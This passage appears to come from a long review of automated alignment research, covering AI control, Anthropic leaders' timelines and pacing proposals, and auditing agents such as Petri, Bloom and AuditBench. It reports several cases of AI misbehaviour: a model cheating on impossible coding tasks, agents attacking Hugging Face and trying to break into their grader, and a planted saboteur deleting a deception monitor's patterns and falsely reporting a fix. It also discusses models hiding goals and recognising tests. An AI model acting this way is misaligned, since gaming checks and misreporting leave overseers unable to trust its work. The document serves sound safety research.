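Bowkis and colleagues consider a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps to estimate the probability that the next is scheming. Nobody can safely measure this by giving a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how well it applies to the powerful system. Bowkis and colleagues think that human judgment on such questions is systematically flawed. Later experiments expose mistakes in many sciences, but a mistake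 in alignment might come to light only after a developer has released a dangerous system.

Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten papers conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least 10%. Papers by copies of the same model may share assumptions that no reviewer has noticed.

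Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse with AI. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. An agent's mistakes may also be unlike a person's. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Agents can produce more research than people have time to review carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow. As evidence that current models still take shortcuts, the paper cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases when given impossible coding tasks. People can catch many such errors today, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to become harder to catch as tasks become more difficult.

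A reader commenting on Leike's January post argued that even a task with a clear score involves many small judgments, such as what to plot or which pattern to mention, so a reviewer can't just separate out the fuzzy parts and check those. Leike had suggested that models could replicate the most interesting results many times. This would catch random mistakes, but copies of one model could all make the same mistake.

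Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, respond to Bowkis and colleagues by choosing a safer kind of task. In their work for the Anthropic Fellows Program, agents tried to correct known faults such as deception and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them). Public benchmarks exist for these faults, so "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". This is a good answer for faults that researchers know how to measure, but it does not answer the wider objection, because people still have to judge whether the benchmark captures the fault and whether a model that passes it is safe in other situations. Chen and colleagues themselves contrast their task with harder ones such as scalable oversight.

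Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing automation on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, and on finished research projects whose results the model has not seen. Researchers could also have one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another searches for them with AI help. These tests would provide some direct evidence on whether people can check the research. Neither Leike's post nor *The Checklist* provides such evidence for the hardest tasks.

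#### Will the gains arrive in time?

The timing depends on how quickly alignment research improves relative to capabilities, but the two use many of the same skills, so an agent that writes better training code helps both. Leike replied in 2022 that AI research would become automated anyway. If so, his plan might not make matters worse, but safety research could still fall behind. In 2026 he warned that recursive self-improvement had begun and that there might not be much time left to learn how to align a superintelligent system.

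Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not been enough to match the higher stakes. The author describes these claims as intuitions, and the graphs deliberately do not show real data. If the assessment is right, audit scores could steadily improve while the gap widens between what models can do and what developers can make safe.

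Developers can influence the outcome by how they allocate resources and by slowing down. Carlsmith listed a lack of computing power, staff and money among the ways an otherwise workable plan could fail, and the reported fate of OpenAI's 20% commitment shows that this danger is real. Bowman's preparations for a pause and Carlsmith's point about restraining frontier development both allow for the possibility that safety research falls behind. The claim that the gains will arrive in time is therefore partly a prediction about technology and partly an assumption about how companies will behave.

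### The circularity objection

If developers need to know that an automated researcher is trustworthy before relying on its research, but need that research to find out, they have no way to begin. Supporters of automation have three main replies.

One proposal, which researchers call control, is to check a model's work instead of trusting the model. Developers would limit what a possibly misaligned model can do and watch it closely, so that it can still produce useful work without being able to sabotage the research. Hubinger considers this a second line of defence that works over some range of capabilities. Carlsmith thought that getting research from a model known to be scheming would be dangerous, since it could deliberately withhold ideas as well as supply bad ones. Checking the work would not easily reveal withheld ideas, because they don't appear in it.

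Another reply is to begin with weaker models that people understand better. Researchers establish that an early model is not scheming, use it to help assess a slightly more capable one, and continue from there. Each step is small, so no model has to assess one far more capable than itself. This avoids the circularity at the start if people can assess the first model by themselves. But mistakes can accumulate, because one wrong assessment could lead researchers to rely on a scheming model to assess its successors. If each assessment independently has a 95% chance of being right, the probability that ten in a row are right is about 60%.

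The remaining reply is to seek evidence that does not depend on the researcher's word. Hubinger is especially hopeful about interpretability. A more capable model can get better at appearing aligned, but he sees no similar reason for it to get better at not thinking about the deception. He also recommends model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so they can test detection methods against a known answer. OpenAI's plan to train misaligned models had the same purpose. Bowman also looks to people with a separate role, including an internal stress-testing team and outside organisations with no financial interest in the company.

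These methods help most when their weaknesses differ. If Claude reads another Claude model's internals, writes the audit and summarises both for the reviewers, three apparently separate sources of evidence may share the same flaw. The circularity objection therefore doesn't rule out automated alignment research, but it becomes harder to answer as AI takes over more of the checking. A developer that wants independent evidence has to deliberately leave some of the checking unautomated, even when automating it would be cheaper.

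### Hubinger's case for continuing the work by hand

Hubinger gave one of the more cautious views from inside the company in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thought most current models were fairly well aligned. In early 2024 he had put the chance that a model's initial training on text would by itself create catastrophic misalignment at 5–10%, and he had since lowered this to 1–5%. He was less reassured by success in correcting bad behaviour that arose in later training, because the misaligned models found so far were easy to identify. They often wrote out their bad intentions, and he expected more capable models to hide them better.

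He called the plan to use an automated researcher on the hard parts of alignment "a very good plan" and said Anthropic should follow it, but he thought people should still work on those parts themselves. Automation would be gradual, so the hard problems would probably still need a lot of human labour when they arrived. People who had never worked on them would not know what to ask of the automated researcher or how to tell whether it was doing well. Solutions might also take a long time to find, and a company racing its competitors might not have that time.

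Hubinger wanted automation to focus on research that would still work when people could no longer judge a model's behaviour directly. One of his examples was learning to design a training process that developers could trust in advance, because by then they might not be able to tell afterwards whether it had worked.

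## What Anthropic's leaders have said about timing and pace

Anthropic's leaders have said more than its researchers about how much time there is for safety research. The researchers have mostly written about what that research needs to achieve. Most of the leaders' dates come from essays on Dario Amodei's own website. The dates are for the arrival of very capable AI, or of AI that builds its own successors, not for handing alignment research to Claude.

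### Interpretability against capability

In April 2025, Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people needed to understand how AI models work internally before the models became overwhelmingly powerful. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Developers could not yet explain in any detail why a model chose one word over another, and he considered it basically unacceptable to know so little about systems with so much autonomy.

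Amodei described this as a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His prediction for the field was more cautious. He would bet strongly that within 5–10 years, or by about 2030 to 2035, it would have a dependable "MRI for AI", a scan that could find problems such as deception or power-seeking even in very advanced models. By his dates, AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" could arrive several years before that scan.

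Amodei expected people to do most of the work. He urged other companies to put more resources into interpretability, and neuroscientists to consider joining the field. He mentioned AI labour only for sorting through what researchers had found. Researchers had identified over 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in one mid-sized Claude model, and they used an AI system to label them. Anthropic was also working on automating the search for circuits, the chains of features that carry out a step of reasoning. One such chain leads from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Amodei did not discuss AI systems proposing or running alignment experiments. He treated growing AI capability almost entirely as something interpretability had to keep up with, rather than as a source of help.

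In a footnote, Amodei wrote that to keep the scan trustworthy, developers should use interpretability like a hidden exam, to check a model that other methods have trained. If they train the model to produce a clean scan, it may learn to do that without becoming any safer. Even repeated checks during one training run gradually make the scan less reliable, because developers change the training in response to the results. An automated agent told to keep adjusting a model until it passes would reduce the scan's reliability much faster than a human team would.

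Amodei hoped that export controls on chips would give the United States a lead of one or two years over China, part of which it could spend on interpretability. But he doubted that companies would slow down, even in democratic countries, and compared the attempt to stopping "a freight train with your toe". He thought a slowdown would be barely possible if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged, and that interpretability was the most likely source of that evidence.

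### When AI might build its successor

In a December 2025 interview with the Guardian, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief scientist, said that people would have to decide sometime between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI systems train their own successors. He was optimistic about keeping AI aligned up to the human level but worried about what would happen beyond it, because nobody could know where the process would lead. Training a successor includes training it to behave well, so the decision also applies to alignment work, unless people keep doing that part themselves.

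Amodei gave shorter timelines the following month in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He repeated his definition of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do at a computer. He thought it could be as little as one or two years away, although it might take considerably longer. In a passage that Lockwood quotes in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Amodei says that the current generation of AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building the next.

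The forecast covers AI development as a whole and does not treat alignment research separately. Amodei's proposed defences against misaligned AI included better training methods, interpretability, monitoring of models in use and transparency laws. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised the essay as a warning of civilisation-level damage unless people intervene quickly and intelligently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the remedies in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that Amodei had essentially affirmed his commitment to racing on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

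In May 2026, a month before he co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, Jack Clark gave a probability of about 30% by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, that an AI system would build its successor with no human involvement, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. These estimates don't cover whether the successor would be safe. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that an unnamed Anthropic co-founder thinks AI could be improving itself without people as soon as 2027. Someone with Clark's probabilities could say that and still expect it not to happen that year.

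By June, Amodei was asking for regulation to match these expectations. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if larger training runs kept producing more capable models for another year or two. He wanted qualified third parties to test the largest models for four dangers, including loss of control and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner, and he wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed. He treated automated research as a hazard to test for and did not discuss AI doing alignment research.

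### The call to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. Second, he was alarmed that OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents went after targets nobody had given them and tried to break into the program grading their work. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

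In 2025 he expected interpretability to provide the compelling evidence of danger, but the speed of progress and something the agents had done openly persuaded him instead.

His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
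3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, placing evaluators inside the company, without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models, including the processes that train them. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

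The second step would need help from the US government, including an exemption from competition law so that rival companies could discuss limits. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the third step has four levels, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level in between is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compared this limit to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their nuclear missiles.

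Amodei believed that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026 about how training goes wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he wanted the time for: more careful operations, alignment with human values, interpretability, and testing. He wrote that pacing would give this time to "frontier AI developers", but did not say there how much of the work they would hand over to their models.

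Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, and that OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. Amodei also needed the American and Chinese governments to agree, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

Two months later, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He proposed a law that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and some pacing of the frontier. He still considered a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. When he made that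 promise, he gave no test for deciding whether AI could be built safely. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible or how he would find out if it wasn't.

Mowshowitz also writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, because both companies have intellectual property to protect. Even full access would not let the public check the evaluators' conclusions, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment show.

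### The dates so far

| Who and when | Date given | Expectation or goal | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, April 2025 | 2026 or 2027 at the earliest | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | In June 2026 he still placed it a year or two ahead |
| Amodei, April 2025 | By 2027 | Interpretability reliably detects most model problems | In September 2026 he wrote that people understood only a tiny fraction of what happens inside models |
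| Amodei, April 2025 | About 2030–2035 | A dependable "MRI for AI" | Not yet due |
| Kaplan, December 2025 | 2027–2030 | A decision on letting AI train its successors | In November 2026 Amodei proposed legal speed limits on self-improvement |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Early 2027 to early 2028, possibly later for powerful AI | Powerful AI, and AI that autonomously builds the next generation | In September 2026 Anthropic reported no fully autonomous work in the research it had measured |
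| Clark, May 2026 | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 | A successor built with no human involvement | In September 2026 Amodei wrote that self-improvement was starting to happen |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Powerful AI, if the scaling trend holds | Not yet due |
| Amodei, September 2026 | March to September 2027 | Misaligned agents capable of taking over the internet | Not yet due |

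Most of these forecasts are about what could happen, so a missed date would not prove them wrong. The estimate for the country of geniuses has moved back by several months to a year, but "as soon as 2026 or 2027" allowed for that. The interpretability goal is a better test because Anthropic can clearly fail to meet it. But researchers can't tell whether a method detects "most" problems unless they know how many a model has. They can count the faults they implant in a test model, but not the undiscovered faults in a commercial one.

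### Speeding up safety work while slowing down AI

Anthropic expects Claude to speed up alignment research, while Amodei asks the industry to slow down so that alignment research can catch up. These positions may seem to conflict, because a slowdown would leave safety researchers working with less capable AI for longer.

The two positions are consistent if AI help makes each year of delay more valuable. Suppose a dangerous model is four years away without AI assistance, and AI assistance doubles the speed of all research. The model then arrives in two years, and safety researchers do four years' worth of work in that time, the same amount as before. If developers delay the model by a year, the researchers do six years' worth. The delay gains them two years' worth of work, compared with one without AI assistance.

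AI may well speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because more capabilities work has a clear score. If AI tripled the speed of capabilities research and doubled the speed of safety research, the model would arrive in 16 months, leaving time for only 32 months' worth of safety work. On this reading, automation is itself a reason to slow down, because an eight-month delay would be needed just to make up the lost safety work.

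Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. During a slowdown, developers could use existing models for alignment research while they hold back stronger ones. In Carlsmith's terms, they would hold the capability frontier still while AI labour widens the safety range. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, similarly suggests that if automated AI research passes a threshold of severe risk, companies should move resources away from the riskiest research and towards work that makes further automation safer. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks.

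This defence depends on what the labour is used for. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies as an AI safety advocate, criticised Anthropic for using massive amounts of computing power to speed up AI research. By Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied that this use was ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. That explains why Anthropic started but is a weak reason to continue. Amodei also argued that setting a good example works far better from the frontier. If so, Anthropic has to keep its models competitive while it asks everyone to slow down.

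Infobae objects that Anthropic promised only one thing it would do alone, which was to let others watch. The slowdown depends on competitors, the US government and foreign rivals, and until they act, Anthropic can keep training at its competitors' pace. Rodriguez explains that no company wants to slow down first because its rivals can win customers, investors and researchers each week it holds back a model. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that the proposal comes from a company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei has partly conceded this point, writing in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

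The international part of the plan has a further tension, because Amodei wants the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China through chip controls. The New Indian Express examines this using a mathematical model of a two-player race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses and the player behind sprints to catch up. That situation ends when the second player comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. The newspaper also doubts that anyone could verify a limit on the speed of AI development. Satellites could count missiles for the SALT arms agreements, but a data centre training the next AI model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could see the difference, though only at companies that let them in.

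Mowshowitz accepts that the slowdown fits with automating alignment research, but he objects to the plan they serve. In *The Curve Bends You*, he describes the AI companies' plan as aligning current models by fixing everyday faults, then having those models work out the rest. The slowdown would allow time for this. He thinks alignment is among the worst tasks to hand to an AI system, even a well-meaning one, because each generation can amplify the mistakes of the last.

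How much an extra year or two would help depends on what is holding alignment research back. If the field mainly lacks labour and careful testing, more time and more AI assistance should both help. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, thinks it lacks knowledge. In an interview quoted by Mowshowitz, he said that alignment is a science problem and that "we don't know how" to solve it. AI systems could still contribute to that science, but nobody can say in advance whether two years would be enough.

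## Agents that audit models and study their internals

While Anthropic's leaders discussed how much time alignment research would need, its researchers were automating one part of it, auditing. Auditing is well suited to automation because much of the work is holding many conversations and then reading them. Anthropic first gave the task to people under controlled conditions, and a few months later gave the same task to agents.

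### The auditing game

When an audit finds no fault, the model may have none, or the auditors may have missed one. Researchers can measure how often auditors miss faults only if they already know which faults are there. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic therefore devised an auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which one team trains a fault into a model and other teams look for it without knowing what it is.

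The hidden goal in this game was to get high scores from reward models, which rate answers during training. The first team trained a language model on invented documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate. The team then trained the model to exploit some of these mistakes and to keep its goal secret. The model also exploited other mistakes that it had seen only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general goal rather than a list of habits.

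Three of the four teams that investigated the model found its goal. The fourth could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data. This is discouraging for outside auditors, who often work under the same restriction.

People cannot play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Expert auditors are also scarce and differ in skill, so results from a few teams aren't statistically meaningful. Agents avoid both problems because researchers can start many copies from the same state, give some of them an extra tool, and measure whether it helps.

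### Three auditing agents

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three agents, each with its own task and its own test.

In the auditing game, the investigator could chat with the model, search the model's training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. In one run, the model's internals suggested that it recommended bottled water too readily, and the investigator confirmed this by questioning the model. Working alone under realistic conditions, the investigator uncovered the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Its main failing was fixating on an early idea.

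The researchers then ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Pooling helps because separate runs get stuck on different ideas. Five independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would succeed at least once about half the time. But a right answer is useful only if it can be told apart from the wrong ones, and an AI system did that too.

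The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning, which fits the experience of the human teams. However, the researchers had used the game while developing the agent, so Anthropic warned that the results might be unrepresentative. The agent also had trouble keeping track of a long investigation in ways that a person would not.

The second agent builds tests for behaviours that a researcher names, such as sycophancy. It designs the test, writes the code, runs it and analyses the results. To check the tests, the researchers applied them to models with the behaviour planted in them and to models without it. The tests distinguished the two in 88% of runs. Most of the failures involved a few behaviours that were subtle or rarely appeared.

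The third agent, a red-teamer, holds hundreds of probing conversations at once and looks for any worrying behaviour rather than a named one. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many possibly worrying transcripts it produced. Anthropic had built it for the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, and it found some of the behaviour described in their system card, including the "spiritual bliss" state, in which long, open-ended conversations drifted into mystical themes.

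### How Petri works

In October 2025, Petri made this kind of red-teaming available to researchers outside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) includes a study that illustrates the steps well. It examines whistleblowing, in which a model reports an organisation's wrongdoing on its own initiative.

A researcher begins with a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of the situation to create. For the whistleblowing study, the instruction describes a fictional organisation in which the model under test (the target) works as an autonomous agent. The target receives a routine task, such as summarising documents for the next day's meeting, with evidence of wrongdoing hidden deep in the files.

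A second model, the auditor, turns the instruction into a simulation. It writes the target's system message, plays the people who talk to the target, and invents tools such as email or file search. The tools do nothing, so the auditor makes up the contents when the target opens a file and the reply when it sends an email. Anthropic also lets the auditor roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach, or write the beginning of the target's answer and have the target continue it.

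When the conversation ends, a judge model reads the transcript. It copies out the important passages, then writes a summary based on them, because judges that skip the copying step invent details more often. It scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 36 dimensions, including deception of the user and self-preservation. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most interesting scores and revises the instruction.

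In the whistleblowing study, the researchers counted only transcripts that scored 9 or 10. Models pursuing a goal of their own were much more likely to report wrongdoing than models working as someone's assistant. In one scenario, a company was pumping clean water into the ocean. The files included a statement that this was harmless, but also messages about keeping it "under wraps". Some models still tried to report the company, although less often than when the wrongdoing was real. Anthropic took this as evidence that models partly act out the story they seem to be in.

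The main advantage is speed. One experiment, on how much models depend on their written reasoning, took Anthropic's researchers more than an afternoon to build by hand and about 15 minutes to rebuild with Petri. But people still had to think of the experiments. The researchers found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios and much better at varying scenarios that a person had written.

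#### The judge

For its first large trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models from several companies. It used five models as both auditors and judges, in all 25 combinations, to reduce the influence of any one model, which also let the researchers compare the judges. OpenAI's GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but mostly agreed with them about other companies' models. Of all the pairs of judges, two Claude models agreed most closely.

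Later Claude models seem to have little of the simplest kind of bias, which is rating a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment in which Anthropic told judges that Claude had written a transcript. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave noticeably higher ratings when told this, while the ratings from Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 changed by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

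This is reassuring about favouritism, but a fair judge can still share the target's blind spots, and this may happen whenever one Claude model checks another. Judges from other companies reduce this risk to the extent that those companies trained them differently.

#### The target's suspicions

Petri's scenarios often contain signs that they are tests. In one, the messages were dated 2024, so a target with more recent training data could infer that the conversation was not live. The auditor also imitated a human user unconvincingly. Compared with real chat records, it used the word "curious" 233 times as often and asked nearly six times as many questions per message. A target that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which would make it look safer than it is.

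Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, introduced two changes intended to make the test harder for targets to recognise. A classifier now checks each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it, and sends it back for a rewrite if it is too implausible. The researchers also rewrote the seed instructions by hand, adding background and making the opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. On Claude models, the changes together cut the rate at which targets recognised the test by a median of 47%, compared with 37% for the classifier alone and 22% for the rewritten instructions alone.

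These figures cover only cases where the target stated its suspicion. Anthropic expected unstated suspicion to fall too but had no firm evidence of how much. Some cues have to stay, because a test of whether a model abuses unusual authority must give it unusual authority. Making the scenarios more natural also led several models to take fewer unrequested actions, and the researchers found from the transcripts that some targets had failed to notice the temptation. A low score can therefore reflect good behaviour or inattention, and a person or another model has to read the transcript closely to tell which.

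### Bloom and AuditBench

IT Brief Australia describes Petri and Bloom as complementary, with Petri giving a broad view and Bloom a closer look at particular behaviours. A researcher gives Bloom a description of one behaviour. Bloom's agents work out what the behaviour would look like, write many scenarios that might elicit it, run them on the target model and score how often the behaviour appears. Bloom does much the same job as the test-building agent of July 2025.

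Anthropic reported similar success with Bloom, which it released in December 2025. Bloom's scores separated models with planted quirks from an ordinary Claude model for nine of ten quirks. The researchers also compared the scores of several judge models with human labels on some transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best, with a correlation of 0.86. These are good results, but Bloom can only test for behaviours that someone has already described.

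*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of how well agents do when they don't know what to look for. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of an open-weights model from Meta, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations and with invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all. Before that training, models taught from documents admitted their behaviour about half the time when asked. The more effective method reduced this to about 2%.

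Researchers deliberately trained faults into models, and an investigator agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make up to ten guesses per audit, and an audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in about 37% of audits with conversation alone, and in only just over 50% with the best tools.

The best tools were fairly simple. They used another model to write a wide variety of prompts, ran them all on the target, and gave the agent the results. One planted behaviour was to lavish praise on Anthropic researchers but treat everyone else normally, which an auditor would be unlikely to discover by chatting. But when the agent had the target write the user's side of a conversation, the target produced messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training had included many such messages. The agent sent those messages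 back to the target, saw the praise, and correctly identified the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents could miss a fault that a tool had revealed, which they call the "tool-to-agent gap". Agents would use a good tool five or ten times and then go back to ordinary conversation. Some followed false leads, and others saw the planted behaviour but dismissed it as incidental. Better tools will therefore improve automated audits only if the agents also get better at interpreting the evidence, which is one of the fuzzier parts of the work.

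#### Planted and natural faults

All of these success rates come from faults that researchers planted because they needed to know the right answer. The rates may not carry over to faults that arise by accident over months of commercial training, since how a model learns a behaviour can affect how easy it is to find. In AuditBench, the same behaviour was substantially easier to find in models that had learned it from documents than in models that had learned it from conversations.

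Natural faults could be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Some are conspicuous, and the red-teaming agent found several in Claude 4 without knowing what to look for. Others may be less consistent than a planted quirk, appearing in one conversation out of many thousands or only during long tasks that the auditor cannot simulate. People can also only plant faults they have thought of, so tests built on planted faults tend to leave out the kinds that nobody has imagined.

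### Agents that read a model's internals

Interpretability can avoid some of these problems because it doesn't depend on the target's fault appearing in conversation. But a model has too many features for people to examine one at a time, so AI systems label them, as in the work Amodei described in 2025. Typically, the labelling model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and describes what they have in common. The label is a guess that may be too broad, or may fit those passages but miss what the feature does elsewhere.

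An auditing agent can treat these labels as clues. In AuditBench, one tool ran 50 generic prompts through the target model and listed the most active features. For a model trained to argue against AI regulation, the list included "regulatory frameworks" and "AI safety policy", although the prompts were about neither. The agent guessed that the model had unusual opinions on the subject and wrote questions to check. The investigator with the bottled water worked the same way. Both agents formed a hypothesis from the model's internals and then tested it on the model's behaviour, so a bad label would have slowed them down but probably not produced a false result.

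Another tool, the activation oracle, uses a language model to answer questions about activations, a method that Anthropic's researchers tried in December 2025. It was the most useful interpretability tool in AuditBench. On one group of models, it raised the success rate for detecting the opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. But its answers were sometimes too vague or unreliable to guide an investigation, and across all the models the best tools for generating prompts did better than any interpretability tool.

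This seems to conflict with the July 2025 experiment, in which interpretability was essential. The results probably differ because the experiments used different kinds of fault. A goal of pleasing reward models is hard to infer from any one answer, while most of the AuditBench behaviours become fairly obvious once someone asks the right question. If so, interpretability helps most with hidden motives, which are also the faults that worry researchers most. But that conclusion relies heavily on one model with one hidden goal.

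#### Measuring whether the model knows

By late 2026, Anthropic was using agents of this kind on its newest models. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company examined Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audit. A judge then scored, from 1 to 10, how far the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect what it did. A score of 6 or more meant the internal evidence was connected to a definite choice or action.

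Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of the transcripts. Among earlier 2026 models, Opus 5.5 did so on 36%, Mythos 5.1 on 35% and Opus 5 on 32%. These percentages come from the model's activations by way of two AI systems, so their precision depends on how well those systems work. But according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 also stated its suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

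cheema credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure this awareness, and objects that the system card hardly estimates its effect. A model that suspects a test might behave better, worse or about the same. Anthropic had studied this in an earlier model, as Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports. Its researchers suppressed the internal signals that represent being tested and ran the audit again. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Opus 4.6 was therefore probably a little less safe in real use than its audit suggested.

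The objection is strong because the size of the effect matters more as the percentage grows. The transcripts in which Mythos 5.2 did not seem to be influenced also can't be assumed to represent the others, because the scenarios with the most dramatic temptations are probably the easiest to recognise as tests, and a developer most wants a reliable answer about those scenarios.

### How far people still check the results

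Anthropic has tested its own release audit much as it tested the agents. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, though not to hide it from auditors. They added two harmless versions and ran the company's internal version of Petri on all five, with the settings it uses for a real release. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in the real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

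He identified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each harmless model one below 50%. In one transcript, the auditor asked a model to repair a crashing program that watches AI systems for signs of deception. The model got the program running again by deleting the patterns the program was supposed to look for, and reported that the problem was fixed.

The agent did much worse without Bowman. Its overall report and average scores exposed only the most blatant of the three sabotaging models. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but this evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of transcripts into one report, because all five models also misbehaved in unrelated and erratic ways. He found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

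This weakness was partly a result of how the experiment was set up. The commercial version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves much less than any of the five, and all three saboteurs would have stood out against it on their scores alone. The test was easy in other respects. None of the saboteurs tried to conceal its actions. Treutlein and colleagues write that it would be much harder to catch a model that merely performs slightly below its ability, since each failure would look like an honest mistake. An auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks, which the researchers had not seen their agents do effectively.

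The experiment also shows how limited the human check is. The audit generated about 2,100 transcripts, and reading them all in two hours would allow less than four seconds for each, so Bowman could read only the ones that the judge had ranked highly. That works well if the judge recognises bad behaviour, but if the judge and the target share a blind spot, the important transcript gets a low score and nobody reads it. Reading a random sample of low-scoring transcripts as well would provide some protection, but it would mean spending many hours on conversations that contain nothing of concern.

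### Audits in release decisions

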